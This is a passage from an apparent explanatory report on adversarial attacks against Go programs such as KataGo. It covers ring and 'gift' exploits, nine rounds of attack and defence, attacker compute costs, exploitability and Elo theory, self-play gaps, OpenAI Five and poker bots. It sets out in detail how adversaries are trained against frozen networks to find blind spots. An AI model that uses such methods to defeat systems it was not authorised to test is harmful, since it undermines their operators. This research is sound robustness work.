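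Each defence worked against the attack it was meant to stop. At 256 visits, KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against the latest adversary, and it also beat the earlier ones. It rarely reached 100%, even though these adversaries play Go badly.

The adversary kept finding new rings, which varied in their position on the board and in the size of the group inside. People would barely notice these differences, and someone who knew how to beat one kind of ring would almost certainly beat them all, but KataGo had to learn them largely one by one. The last adversary, which KataGo had not trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training it took 26% as much compute as training the final KataGo network, including the compute for the earlier adversaries that the network had trained against.

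An attacker would not normally have the intermediate versions of KataGo to train against, so Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary against only the final network. They started it from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to attack rings, but it learned a ring attack anyway. The new adversary surrounded KataGo's ring while leaving many of its own stones open to immediate capture. KataGo could have saved itself by capturing one of those stones, but instead filled the ring's last liberty. Training this adversary took 5% as much computing power as training KataGo. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. Another adversary, which started from the finished ring attack, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

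The low win rates at 4,096 visits are the best sign of progress in these experiments, but they don't show that the network is safe at that level, because the last adversary from the nine rounds still won most of its games there. An adversary that has stopped improving might also improve abruptly with more training. The original adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days (here, days of work by one Nvidia V100 processor) and then abruptly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

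The nine rounds of training also made KataGo somewhat weaker at ordinary play, although playing well and resisting attack do not conflict in principle in Go. Its rating at 4,096 visits fell by 107 points to about 5,000, and it lost 66% of games against the 2022 network from which it had started. It was still far stronger than any human.

### A different kind of network

The superhuman programs that had lost to ring attacks probably all used convolutional networks, although two are closed-source. Each layer of a convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points, so information about distant parts of the board has to travel through many layers. Wu had suggested that such a network learns a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large groups. A transformer, the design behind most language models, lets distant parts of the board exchange information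 directly.

Tseng and colleagues therefore built a Go program around a vision transformer, a version of this design made for images. It learned only from games against itself, so it could not have copied the weakness from KataGo. They estimated that it reached the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits and slightly exceeded it at 65,536.

The team also paid two professionals to play the transformer, and describes the games on its project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The transformer beat Yilun Yang and split two games with Ryan Li. Li won the first game with the "flying dagger", a complicated corner opening. Early versions of KataGo had also handled this opening badly, until Wu added positions from it to the training. The transformer had not received that extra training.

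Without retraining, the original ring adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After retraining, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits, and found this attack the easiest of the new ones to carry out by hand.

A small test by Tseng and colleagues showed that the mistake was specific to the ring. They set up a ring on an 11-by-11 board in a position that Black was winning. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White an average winning chance of about 80%. When they broke the ring by swapping one stone, its estimate fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, it judged the original position correctly.

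The experiment rules out convolution as the only cause, but a much deeper transformer might still do better. Tseng and colleagues doubted that a few more layers would help, because their transformer also lost on 13-by-13 boards, where a network has less distance to cover.

Combining convolutional and transformer layers may help a little. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a purely convolutional network with one in which three of the ten blocks were transformers, both trained on a million games between strong human players. In a test based on 24 games from Wang and colleagues, the original attack's success rate was 70% against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. The mixed network also won 61% of its games against a set of KataGo networks, compared with 54% for the convolutional one. But the test used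 a fixed attack, and retrained adversaries have regained much of their success against KataGo in the past.

### What each side pays

Blocking a known attack takes little compute. Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used 282 GPU-days to train KataGo to defend itself and 5,114 to train the adversaries, about 18 times as much. The compute needed to find new attacks has risen less clearly. In the table, the compute for each attack includes the compute used to train any earlier adversary it started from.

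| Network under attack | Attack | GPU-days to train | Share of the network's own training cost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring | 2,223 | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring | 3,378 | 13% | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,476 | 13% | 65% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 1,865 | 6% | 91% at 512 visits |
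| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 3,671 | 9% | 75% at 4,096 visits |
| After nine rounds | Last adversary | 7,337 | 26% | 59% at 4,096 visits |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained ring | 1,401 | 5% | 4% at 4,096 visits |

Wang and colleagues put the compute used to train the original attack at 14% of KataGo's. Tseng and colleagues give a lower share because they estimate that KataGo's training used more compute.

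The ring attack on the May 2024 network took about two-thirds more compute than the original and won less often. The compute used to train KataGo nearly doubled over the same period, so the attack still took roughly a tenth as much compute as the training. Someone who already had the adversary from May 2023 would have needed only another 293 GPU-days. The nine rounds raised the compute requirement more, to about a quarter of the network's training compute for an attack that worked against deep search.

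These results support, but don't prove, a reliability ceiling for this way of building Go programs. Adaptive attacks beat every defended network and never took a prohibitive amount of compute. But a single research group ran nearly all the tests, using one basic method of attack, and ring positions never made up more than a small part of KataGo's own training.

None of the defended networks was human-robust, even by the weakest standard. An amateur who took over at the right moment could stop each attack almost every time, usually by capturing the adversary's stones inside the ring before losing the ring. None of the networks was strongly robust in its use of search either. Against the most effective adversaries, KataGo needed more extra search to start winning than it needed against a copy of itself. However, extra search worked well against the gift attack and the separately trained ring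 attack.

The defences failed mainly because KataGo did not generalise from the rings it had seen to new ones. Convolution had been ruled out as the sole cause, so Tseng and colleagues suspected self-play, because a program that only plays opponents of equal strength gains little from exploring such positions.

They thought full robustness might be possible but would probably need significant design changes. One approach is to find more efficient ways of generating attacks, so that a program can train against many more of them. Another is to replace ordinary self-play with methods that train against a varied population of strategies or aim for play that no opponent can exploit. A third is to let the program keep learning while attackers probe it, so they can't practise against a frozen copy. This would suit a program that runs on its owner's servers, but not one that attackers can download,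 because they could freeze their own copy.

### KataGo's strength since 2022

KataGo kept improving at ordinary Go while these weaknesses remained. Tseng and colleagues estimated that the December 2023 network was superhuman at 64 visits, while the 2022 network needed about 128. The May 2024 network was slightly stronger but still lost most of its games to the larger ring.

KataGo has continued to get stronger, according to its public training log. A larger network was added in May 2024, in a series described in the log as by far the strongest so far for a given number of visits. Outside contributors supplied strong new networks in March and April 2026. In July 2026, KataGo released its first official version to support transformers, which are described in the log as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. Self-play began switching to transformers in August, and one now has the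 highest reliable rating of any network in the run. In September, the developers reported that training problems were probably still limiting the transformers' performance.

KataGo rates its networks by playing them against each other at equal visits. This may inflate the ratings slightly, and it favours larger networks, which use more computation per visit. The project includes a variety of networks in these games to reduce the risk that one rates highly only because it does well against particular opponents.

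Shin Jin-seo's match win with a two-stone head start is no reason to doubt the rise in strength. KataGo beat Shin heavily in the first game. In the second, according to 羊城晚报, Shin chose the flying dagger to fill part of the board early and leave KataGo less room to catch up. Shin was protecting the head start, not attempting a ring attack.

KataGo's ordinary play improved while the flaw remained, which is strong evidence against a progress ceiling in Go, at least up to May 2024. The transformer experiment is further evidence, because the program became both stronger and more vulnerable to the original ring adversary as it trained. So did a convolutional network that the team trained for comparison.

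The KataGo project also treats strength and reliability as separate qualities. Its *Extra Networks* page, which covers networks from outside the main run, lists one that was about as strong as the official networks in April 2025, or slightly stronger, but might lack their latest fixes for blind spots. Another, from September 2025, seems to have been tuned to beat very strong opponents and, according to the page, might play poorly when behind or in unfamiliar positions.

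Work on KataGo's blind spots continued through 2025, but there appears to be no published attack test on any KataGo network newer than May 2024. Nobody has shown whether a new adversary could beat the transformers of 2026. Tseng and colleagues' attack on a transformer gives reason to doubt that switching to transformers removes the weakness by itself. But their transformer was weaker than the current networks and had no training on ring positions, which KataGo's training run has included for years.

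## How can a player beat every champion and still lose to a weak strategy?

KataGo's rating kept rising while new adversaries kept beating it. This is possible because a rating reflects results against the opponents a program usually meets, while an attack uses the opponent the program does worst against. Game theorists use exploitability to measure performance against that worst-case opponent.

### Measuring the worst case

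In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. Let v(π, σ) be the average score of a player using strategy π against an opponent using strategy σ, and let v* be the player's average score when both sides play perfectly, which is the value of the game. A best response to π is the strategy σ that holds the player to the lowest score. Exploitability is the resulting shortfall:

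exploitability of π = v* − min v(π, σ), with the minimum taken over every possible σ

When the two sides have different roles, like Black and White in Go, *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) averages the shortfall over both. If neither side has a shortfall, the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

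If a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, the value of the game is 0. Someone who always plays rock loses every round to paper and has an exploitability of 1. Someone who plays rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each, has an exploitability of 0.1, because an opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the rounds and loses 30%. Only a player who chooses each option at random a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

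That perfect player only breaks even against someone who always plays rock. Always playing paper would win every round against that opponent but lose every round to someone who always plays scissors. The best strategy against one opponent can therefore be terrible in general, as the Go adversary's is.

In Go, exploitability is a crude measure. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, two perfect players who alternate colours will average 0.5 each, so no program's exploitability can exceed 0.5. The ring adversary's 97.3% win rate means KataGo scored 0.027 per game, so its exploitability is at least 0.473. A program that always resigned on its first move would have an exploitability of 0.5. Timbers and colleagues note that in chess, too, a strong program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as one that always resigns, though it is obviously the better player. They suggest also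 measuring how much training an attacker needs, as Tseng and colleagues later did for Go.

### Why ratings miss the weakness

The Elo system gives each player a single rating and predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player who wins a share p of games against an opponent should be rated 400 × log10(p / (1 − p)) points higher than that opponent. The ring adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so by this formula it should be rated 400 × log10(0.973 / 0.027), or about 620 points, above KataGo.

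Adding that to KataGo's estimated rating of about 4,500 would put the adversary above 5,100, compared with 3,845 for the world's top player. Yet novices regularly beat the adversary, although these ratings imply that a novice never should and that the top player should win only about one game in 1,500.

The Elo system assumes that strength is transitive, so if A beats B and B beats C, A should usually beat C. But the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong human players, those players beat novices, and novices beat the adversary. No set of ratings can represent this non-transitive loop, because each player would need a higher rating than the one it beats, which would put the adversary above itself. A rating therefore depends on whom a player has faced. The adversary would top a league that contained only itself and KataGo, but it ranked near the bottom on a public server.

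The attack barely lowers KataGo's rating, because hardly any of its opponents use it. A player that chose the wrong move in one in a million of the positions it met in ordinary games would, at 100 moves per game, make a mistake in about one game in 10,000. Even if that mistake always lost it the game, its results would be almost indistinguishable from those of perfect play. A tester would need about 30,000 ordinary games to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake.

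If an opponent knows the position and can steer every game towards it, the player loses every time, although its skill has not changed. The player's average error rate is the sum of d(s) × e(s) over all positions s, where d(s) is how often play reaches s and e(s) is the chance of an error there. Ordinary training and testing measure this sum using the values of d found in ordinary play. An attacker raises the error rate by changing d, while e stays the same.

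The example assumes that the opponent can force the position, which isn't always possible. But in Go, an attacker chooses half the moves and can study how a program with fixed weights tends to respond. KataGo also misjudges a family of ring positions, so an attacker has many to aim for.

More self-play might not correct such an error quickly. The imaginary player would encounter it in only 0.01% of its games. Wu started 0.08% of games from ring positions, and training still took a long time to stop the original attack.

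### Why self-play leaves gaps

A program that trains against itself might be expected to find and repair its own weaknesses, because its opponent is always being trained to beat it. Mathematicians have proved that this works for idealised forms of self-play, such as fictitious play, which dates from 1951. In fictitious play, each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the average of the opponent's past play. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium.

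The averaging matters because a program that trains only to beat its latest version can go in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, it would go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and never get less exploitable. Under fictitious play, it responds to its whole history of play. If that history has too much rock, paper is the best response, and adding paper eventually makes scissors the best response. The program still switches between the three, but their shares of the history each approach a third.

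The proof also requires a true best response at every step, which means checking every possible way of beating the opponent, and Go is far too large for that. KataGo's training improves its play only in positions that its own games reach, using a limited search that relies on the network's existing evaluations. If both copies wrongly evaluate a ring as safe, neither is likely to attack it, so the error rarely shows up in their games. Tseng and colleagues describe this as getting stuck in a local equilibrium, where small changes in play bring no benefit even though a very different strategy would win easily.

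### The spinning top

There was a serious argument that strong Go programs would escape this problem. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that the games people enjoy share the shape of a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents the amount of non-transitivity at each skill level. The top is wide in the middle because beginners and average players have many styles that beat one another in loops. It narrows towards the upper end, where the outcome depends mostly on skill, and towards the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything.

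"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a loop of at least 2^1000 strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In the proof, players use their early moves as a code to tell each other which strategy they are following. Each player then looks up the opponent in a table and deliberately wins or loses to match the result listed there. Since the table can contain any pattern of results, it can contain a loop of this length. But these are weak strategies that nobody would use in a real game, and the proof does not show that loops disappear among strong players.

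Czarnecki and colleagues relied on experiments for that. They created about 1,000 players for each of several games, using standard search methods with different depths and random seeds, and included some players that tried to lose. The results had the predicted shape. Human games offer some support too. *JiangJun* (2023), a paper on an AI system for xiangqi (Chinese chess), analysed more than 10,000 games from an online platform and found the most non-transitivity at middling levels of skill.

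Wang and colleagues presented their result as evidence against the idea that comparisons involving very strong programs are mostly transitive. How strongly it counts against the theory depends on the version. In the strictest version, strategies fall into layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Players who form a loop must then all belong to the same layer, which would put KataGo alongside novices. Either the strict version is wrong for Go, or a player's layer is a very poor measure of skill.

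Czarnecki and colleagues did not think that real games fit this model exactly, and they also offered a looser version. It groups strategies into clusters and requires only that a higher cluster, taken as a whole, does at least as well as a lower one. A single strong strategy can still lose to a single weak one, so KataGo's defeats do not contradict the looser version, but neither does it guarantee that a particular strong program will avoid such defeats.

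The experiments could not have settled the matter, because none of the sampled players had been trained to exploit another, and the Go games were played on only a 3 by 3 board. Random samples of players can show which styles commonly beat which, but they are unlikely to include a strategy that took a million games to find. The paper also acknowledged that training can produce weak, highly exploitable strategies that happen to beat the current opponent, and that loops may be a bigger problem for AI systems than for people.

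Czarnecki and colleagues proved that if a training population includes an entire cluster, any strategy that beats every member must belong to a higher cluster. In their simulations, small populations cycled among strategies without making progress, while populations above a certain size almost always reached the best strategies. They expected the required variety to shrink as players improved, which would explain why simple self-play had worked so well in Go. Self-play did produce ordinary strength, but KataGo seems to have needed opponents that its self-play never supplied to become robust.

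### Other superhuman players

Timbers and colleagues developed a general method of searching for such opponents. Like the attack on KataGo, it trains an attacker against a frozen player and uses that player's move predictions in the search. In small games where they could calculate exploitability exactly, the method found between 86% and almost 100% of it.

They then attacked copies of AlphaZero they had trained themselves. In Go, the attacker learned to win however much search the copy used, though more search made the exploit take longer to find. The exploit resembled the passing attack on KataGo and also depended on computer scoring. AlphaZero's network gave passing a very low probability, so its search hardly considered passing until the end of the game. The network then wrongly predicted that passing would win. In one case, further search cut the estimated chance of winning to 0.23,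 but the program still passed because that move had already collected so many visits.

The win rates against AlphaZero mentioned earlier, 90% without search and 65% at 800 visits, are later results from the same project. Wang and colleagues estimate that the 800-visit version was between a top-300 human player and slightly superhuman in strength. An exploit that relies on computer scoring is also weaker evidence of bad play than capturing a ring.

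In chess, by contrast, the attacker beat an early version of the program but failed against versions with at least twice as much training. Timbers and colleagues thought the attacker had never won a game it could learn from, so its failure does not show that the program was robust. The program was also not superhuman. With search, it could beat the chess program Stockfish at level five but no higher.

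OpenAI Five provides a test with human attackers. It played Dota 2 with some restrictions on characters and items. In this video game, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, in two straight games. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days to find out how exploitable it was (OpenAI, 2019). The company already knew that clever strategies could beat an earlier one-on-one version.

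*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 competitive games, or 99.4%. That total includes 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, often because they were losing. Without those games, OpenAI Five's win rate was still 99%. The 42 human wins came from 29 teams.

One team had ten of the 42 human wins, and only three others won three in a row, Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reported. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes the ten wins as a streak. A team with a 1% chance in each game would almost never win ten in a row, so this one had evidently found a way to beat the bots.

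The human players avoided the large fights at which OpenAI Five excelled and spread out to attack along separate paths. They also killed the computer-controlled soldiers heading for the human base, because buildings there are much harder to damage without soldiers nearby. Invisibility let the players strike buildings and escape, and OpenAI Five was slow to defend the central structure whose loss ends the game.

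In GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, Greg Brockman of OpenAI said nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that affect hand-programmed bots. The evidence partly supports him. The people who beat OpenAI Five were mostly very good players, and nothing suggests the ten-win strategy would lose to beginners, as the Go adversary does. OpenAI Five had also trained against its past versions in 20% of its games, which brings practical self-play a little closer to fictitious play. But four days of human play is a much weaker test than training an adversary, and KataGo's blind spot persisted through three years of public use.

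OpenAI Five's weaknesses did not mean that progress had reached a limit. Berner and colleagues used the same general method to train a second version from scratch, with about 20% of the computing power used for the first, and it won more than 98% of its games against the original.

### What happened in poker

Strength and exploitability are even more clearly separate in poker than in Go. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested leading programs for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players can bet any amount they have. In that year's main competition, the top three programs won or lost against one another by less than 0.024 big blinds per hand, where a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand.

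Lisý and Bowling's attacker used the program's strategy to work out how likely it was to hold each possible pair of cards, given its bets so far. It then chose the best immediate bet, assuming that nobody would raise again. This method can only underestimate exploitability, yet the attacker won several big blinds per hand. Every program they tested was more exploitable than a player who immediately folds every hand, which loses only 0.75 big blinds per hand.

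These programs had calculated near-perfect strategies for a simplified game that treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes. The attacker won by using differences that the simplified game ignored, mostly between cards. The programs' rivals used similar simplifications, so matches against them hardly revealed the problem.

By contrast, *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) presents a computed strategy for two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the bet sizes. A perfect opponent could beat this strategy by only 0.000986 big blinds per hand on average. Someone who played the perfect counter-strategy for 12 hours a day over 70 years would still have about a one in 20 chance of finishing behind.

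Their algorithm, CFR+, also learns by playing against itself, but it goes through every decision in the game on every pass. At each decision, it keeps a running total for each action, called regret, of how much better that action would have done than the strategy it was using. It chooses actions in proportion to their regret, and resets negative totals to zero so that an action can return quickly once it becomes useful. As the players' regret per round shrinks, they get closer to a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy. Because the algorithm visits every position, it doesn't miss an error just because the position is rare.

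The resulting player is robust, but it does not win as much as possible from weak opponents. Timbers and colleagues ran CFR+ on a miniature form of poker, and it won only about 30% of what it could have won from a highly exploitable program. It wins safely but does not adapt to an opponent's mistakes, much like the random player who only breaks even against an opponent who always plays rock.

Limit hold'em is strong evidence against a reliability ceiling for game-playing programs in general, but the method used to solve it is hard to extend to larger games. Limit hold'em has about 10^14 decision points, and solving it took 900 years of processor time. No-limit hold'em has about 10^160 and Go about 10^170, so no computer can go through them all. Wang and colleagues point to related methods that can handle Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a game tree even larger than Go's. But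 nobody can calculate exact exploitability in games of that size, so researchers can only test a program's robustness there by attacking it.

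## Does the Go failure show that the program does not understand the game?

KataGo's exploitability doesn't explain why such a strong program falls into a trap that a beginner would avoid. Sceptics blame shallow competence.

### The case against KataGo

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-authored the original attack, told the Financial Times in February 2023 that people had been "far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines". The newspaper also reported his view that such systems understand only the specific situations they have encountered before and cannot generalise in ways that people find easy. That May, Russell (2023) wrote in *Progress Report*, a review of the year at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, that Go programs "do not really 'understand' Go in the traditional sense".

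Russell's review links this to the fact that nobody can explain how a deep network chooses its moves. That is weak evidence that the program does not understand Go, because nobody can explain in detail how a professional player's brain chooses moves either. The defeat is better evidence, because the program lost to what the review calls a silly strategy that no human would fall for.

Marcus, in *David beats Go-liath*, wrote that he had always wondered whether AlphaGo deeply understood Go or relied partly on huge amounts of data "without true depth". He pointed out that the "deep" in deep learning refers to the number of layers in a network and does not imply conceptual depth. He concluded, more cautiously than Russell, that however good such a system looks, we can never be sure that it can extend what it knows to new circumstances.

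The strongest evidence for the sceptics came a year later, when Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and defence and KataGo kept losing to new kinds of ring. They concluded that the best Go programs fail to represent a feature that amateurs learn easily, even after training on many examples in which it decides the game.

The missing concept is also basic. Go has few concepts, and players learn about liberties and about live and dead groups almost at once. The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* says that players improve largely by getting better at recognising and using these concepts. Its author had been certain that AlphaGo's successors had learned them robustly. A teacher would doubt that a student knew what a total was if the student could add up any column of figures but got the wrong answer whenever the figures were arranged in a circle. Sceptics doubt KataGo's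 understanding of Go for the same reason.

### A rule that fails on rings

Wu suspects that KataGo counts a ring's liberties more than once, because a convolutional network passes information from one point to the next.

Wu explained the steps in a reply to the forum post. Suppose a stone receives a count of three liberties in the direction of its eastern neighbour from that neighbour, and has one liberty of its own to the north. It passes a count of four to its western neighbour. Counts also travel the other way, and each stone can combine them into a total for the group.

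This works when the group is a line or a branching tree, because each message eventually reaches an end. In a ring, a message can return to where it started, so the network counts the same liberties again. If a ring of 12 stones has three liberties left and a message moves one stone per layer, the network will have counted three liberties after 12 layers and nine after 36. The group then looks safe, even though the opponent can capture it in three moves. Real networks are more complicated, but the example shows how a rule can be accurate on most groups and badly wrong on rings.

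Wu contrasted two definitions. The correct one counts each empty point next to a group once. The other starts from one stone and adds up the empty points next to each connected stone, with a correction for points that the group touches from several sides. The first is more elegant, but the second is easier to compute because it doesn't require keeping track of which points have already been counted. Programmers make the same mistake when they write a procedure for exploring a network and forget to mark the places it has visited, which works if the network is a tree but fails if it contains loops.

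Training put little pressure on the program to correct the error, because the positions that expose it are rare. Wu estimated that large rings that are not already safe for other reasons occur in less than 0.1% of games. Among top professionals, a notable case occurs only every few years and is usually reported in Go news. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are common but cause no errors, because a few layers are enough to take in the whole shape.

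Wu's hypothesis also bears on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts because some ways of dividing up the world are much easier to find than others. The forum post counts KataGo as evidence against this, since the network learned a concept close to the human concept of a liberty but not identical to it. If Wu is right, there were two simple concepts to find, and ordinary games contained almost nothing to distinguish them.

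### The evidence for Wu's hypothesis

Wu tested the idea by editing positions and watching KataGo's prediction of who would own each point at the end. Across many positions, the large error appeared when Wu added a connection that closed a ring, but not when one group surrounded another without linking back to itself. Whether the liberties lay inside or outside the ring made no difference. The forum poster had objected that KataGo handles simpler problems with liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supported the hypothesis, because KataGo solves those problems until a ring is present.

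Years earlier, Wu had trained networks with too few layers to carry information across the whole board. When a group had two eyes, these networks correctly predicted that the stones near the eyes would survive, but they were unsure about distant stones in the same group. This is direct evidence that such networks judge groups by passing information along them.

In the 2023 forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, the Go player RobertJasiek asked how Wu could know any of this without examining the network's internals. Wu answered, "Definitely it's not proven!" Elsewhere, Wu estimated a more than 70% chance that the hypothesis captures the main reason for the failure.

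Wu recalled in the same thread that the misjudgement of rings first came to light in about 2020 or 2021, and that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, Wu thought, MiniGo all shared it. So specialists knew that these programs misread such positions before anyone had found a reliable way to beat them from an empty board. Adam Gleave, one of the attack's authors, told Marcus that the team had started by building a board position by hand that KataGo completely misjudged, which convinced them that it had major blind spots.

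To examine the inner workings of KataGo's network, Wang and colleagues prepared pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, so that a ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The difference hardly affected the score and did not change the best move or the safety of any group, but KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

KataGo's network had about 40 main layers, each of which produced 256 channels, or grids with one number for each point on the board. In layer 26, two or three channels differed across the entire board depending on whether the ring was complete. The same channels stood out when the researchers compared the network with a later version that had trained on ring positions. As a control, they changed a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and the channels no longer stood out.

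This is evidence that the network can detect the ring. Closing the ring changes the network's internal state a great deal, but the resulting evaluation is wrong. The counting error Wu described would have that effect, but so might other errors. Wang and colleagues noted that the problem may not start at layer 26, because clear differences between the versions before and after ring training began to appear around layers 16 to 22. They suggested trying to repair the channels. A successful repair would be much stronger evidence than a correlation in a few hand-picked positions.

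The transformer that Tseng and colleagues built does not have to pass counts from neighbour to neighbour, so it tests one part of the hypothesis. It still lost to ring attacks, but this does not contradict Wu, who wrote before the experiment that a transformer might or might not have less trouble with rings. The other part of the hypothesis, that rings were too rare for training to favour the correct rule, applies to any network that learns from ordinary self-play, and it fits well with Tseng and colleagues' suspicion that self-play is to blame.

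KataGo's improvement after Wu added ring positions to its training is harder to reconcile with a single faulty rule. Within two months, its predictions had changed dramatically in many of these positions, but most of the improvement was in positions only a few moves from the capture. Wu expected the learning to spread to earlier positions over several generations of the network. If the network had replaced a wrong way of counting with the right one, its judgement should have improved on every kind of ring at about the same time. The gradual, uneven improvement looks more like learning many cases separately, as the sceptics would expect.

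### How large is the gap?

A defender of KataGo can accept all this and reply that the gap is tiny. If large rings decide fewer than one game in a thousand, a rule that fails only on them hardly inflates KataGo's rating. KataGo also solves new capturing races without rings in game after game, so it must have learned something general about liberties.

The reply is right about how often the gap matters in ordinary play, but the gap covers many kinds of position. Rings differ in size, in whether they contain an eye, in the state of the group inside and in how many liberties each side has. Wu has pointed out that these features combine into an enormous number of distinct fights, and that what a network learns from ordinary fights does not carry over to them well enough. An adversary needs only one that the network still misplays. This variety also somewhat weakens the evidence from the nine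 rounds. KataGo saw many rings, but each adversary tended to repeat one kind, so its training was less varied than the number of games suggests, although a person needs very little variety to learn the lesson.

The "gift" attack exposed another gap, besides rings. It depended on the rule against repeating a position, and Wu found that the network's predictions in the positions it exploits stay the same whichever version of that rule is in force. The version almost never affects the right move, and similar shapes are usually harmless in real games. In both the ring and "gift" failures, the network seems to have learned a rule that works almost everywhere and missed a rare exception. There are probably other such exceptions, and KataGo's rating doesn't show where they are.

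Still, the program's lack of a concept in one part of the game does not show that it lacks concepts elsewhere. The best evidence of real skill is that people can learn from these programs. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted concepts from the internal workings of AlphaZero's chess network. They kept those that were absent from a record of top human games and that another network could learn. Four leading grandmasters then studied example positions, and all four got better at solving positions that illustrated the concepts. The sample was small, and the game was chess, not Go. But if the program had only memorised positions, the grandmasters would have had nothing general to learn from it.

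In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. Move quality rose markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Professionals also played new moves more often, and their new moves were better than before. The researchers used a Go program to judge quality, so part of the rise may reflect players agreeing with programs more often. Still, professionals would be unlikely to keep adopting the programs' ideas if those ideas lost them games.

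In *go lives*, Lantz interviewed the Go teacher Nate Morse about Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo in July 2026. Morse said he learns from KataGo by experiment. He guesses that a different move would have been worth half a point more, checks KataGo's estimate, and revises his theory if the estimate differs. Once, while studying a game that KataGo played against itself, he thought it had overlooked a clever move about 50 moves ahead, but the program's data showed that it had already taken the move into account.

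Morse also thought that Shin calculated sequences of moves better than KataGo in all three games, and that KataGo's great advantage was its judgement of which positions are good. If he is right, KataGo's usual strength and its worst failure both come from the network's evaluation of the board. That evaluation is better than any person's on most boards and worse than a beginner's on some boards with rings, so a single answer to whether KataGo "understands Go" would leave out this difference.

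### Competence, performance and shortcuts

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, applied to AI a distinction from psychology and linguistics between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does in a particular test). For example, someone who knows a word may fail to say it because of a sore throat. Firestone argued that researchers should give people and machines comparable constraints before concluding that a machine failed because it lacks some knowledge.

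KataGo's failure partly fits this description. Its search follows the rules of Go exactly, so once the search reaches the capture of a ring, it removes the stones correctly. With more search, KataGo also found a winning move in most of the lost positions that the researchers first re-examined, so in those positions it needed only more time to find the right answer.

But lack of time doesn't excuse the failure in general. In other positions even a billion visits did not help, while a person can solve many ring positions by counting a few liberties. KataGo's own network holds it back by steering the search away from the danger. Firestone's distinction therefore helps to locate the error in the network rather than in the program's grasp of the rules. It doesn't settle whether the program as a whole understands rings, because the answer depends on how much search we allow it.

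A closer match is the shortcut, which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. In one of their examples, a network that seems to recognise cows fails when the cow is not on grass, because it has learned to use the grass. If Wu is right, adding up liberties without checking for repeats is a shortcut in this sense, and large rings are where it fails.

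The comparison also shows that shallow competence comes in degrees. The network in the cow example relies on grass, which has nothing to do with what makes an animal a cow. KataGo's supposed rule uses relevant evidence, since liberties do decide whether a group can survive, but combines it wrongly in one type of case. Calling the rule a shortcut explains why high scores could hide the problem, but not how much of KataGo's other skill depends on shortcuts, which is what worried Russell and Marcus.

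The Go evidence supports the limited claim that KataGo's competence is shallow. KataGo lacks a fully general concept of when a group is safe, and training on examples has not reliably given it one. The evidence does not support the broader claim that its strength in ordinary play is an illusion. Marcus's cautious conclusion is the best supported, because nobody could have known from KataGo's results alone that it misjudged the liberties of ring-shaped groups.

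### Was KataGo ever superhuman?

The forum post's title comes from its author's stronger claim that no Go program is superhuman if a strong amateur can repeatedly beat the best one. A commenter called the title misleading because a computer had used a large amount of computing power to find the winning strategy, and the human had only carried it out.

The author replied that chess players prepare with computers all the time. If someone used a computer to study the world's top player, Magnus Carlsen, found a flaw in a favourite opening and won, everyone would say that person had beaten Carlsen. The commenter thought the comparison failed if the computer could consult a simulated Carlsen millions of times. The author answered that nobody can memorise all the resulting variations, so a person has to take a general idea into the game. In the author's view, someone who learns such an idea and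 applies it on an unfamiliar board has played the game.

This is a good argument that Pelrine's wins were Pelrine's own, but whether KataGo was superhuman depends on what the word means:

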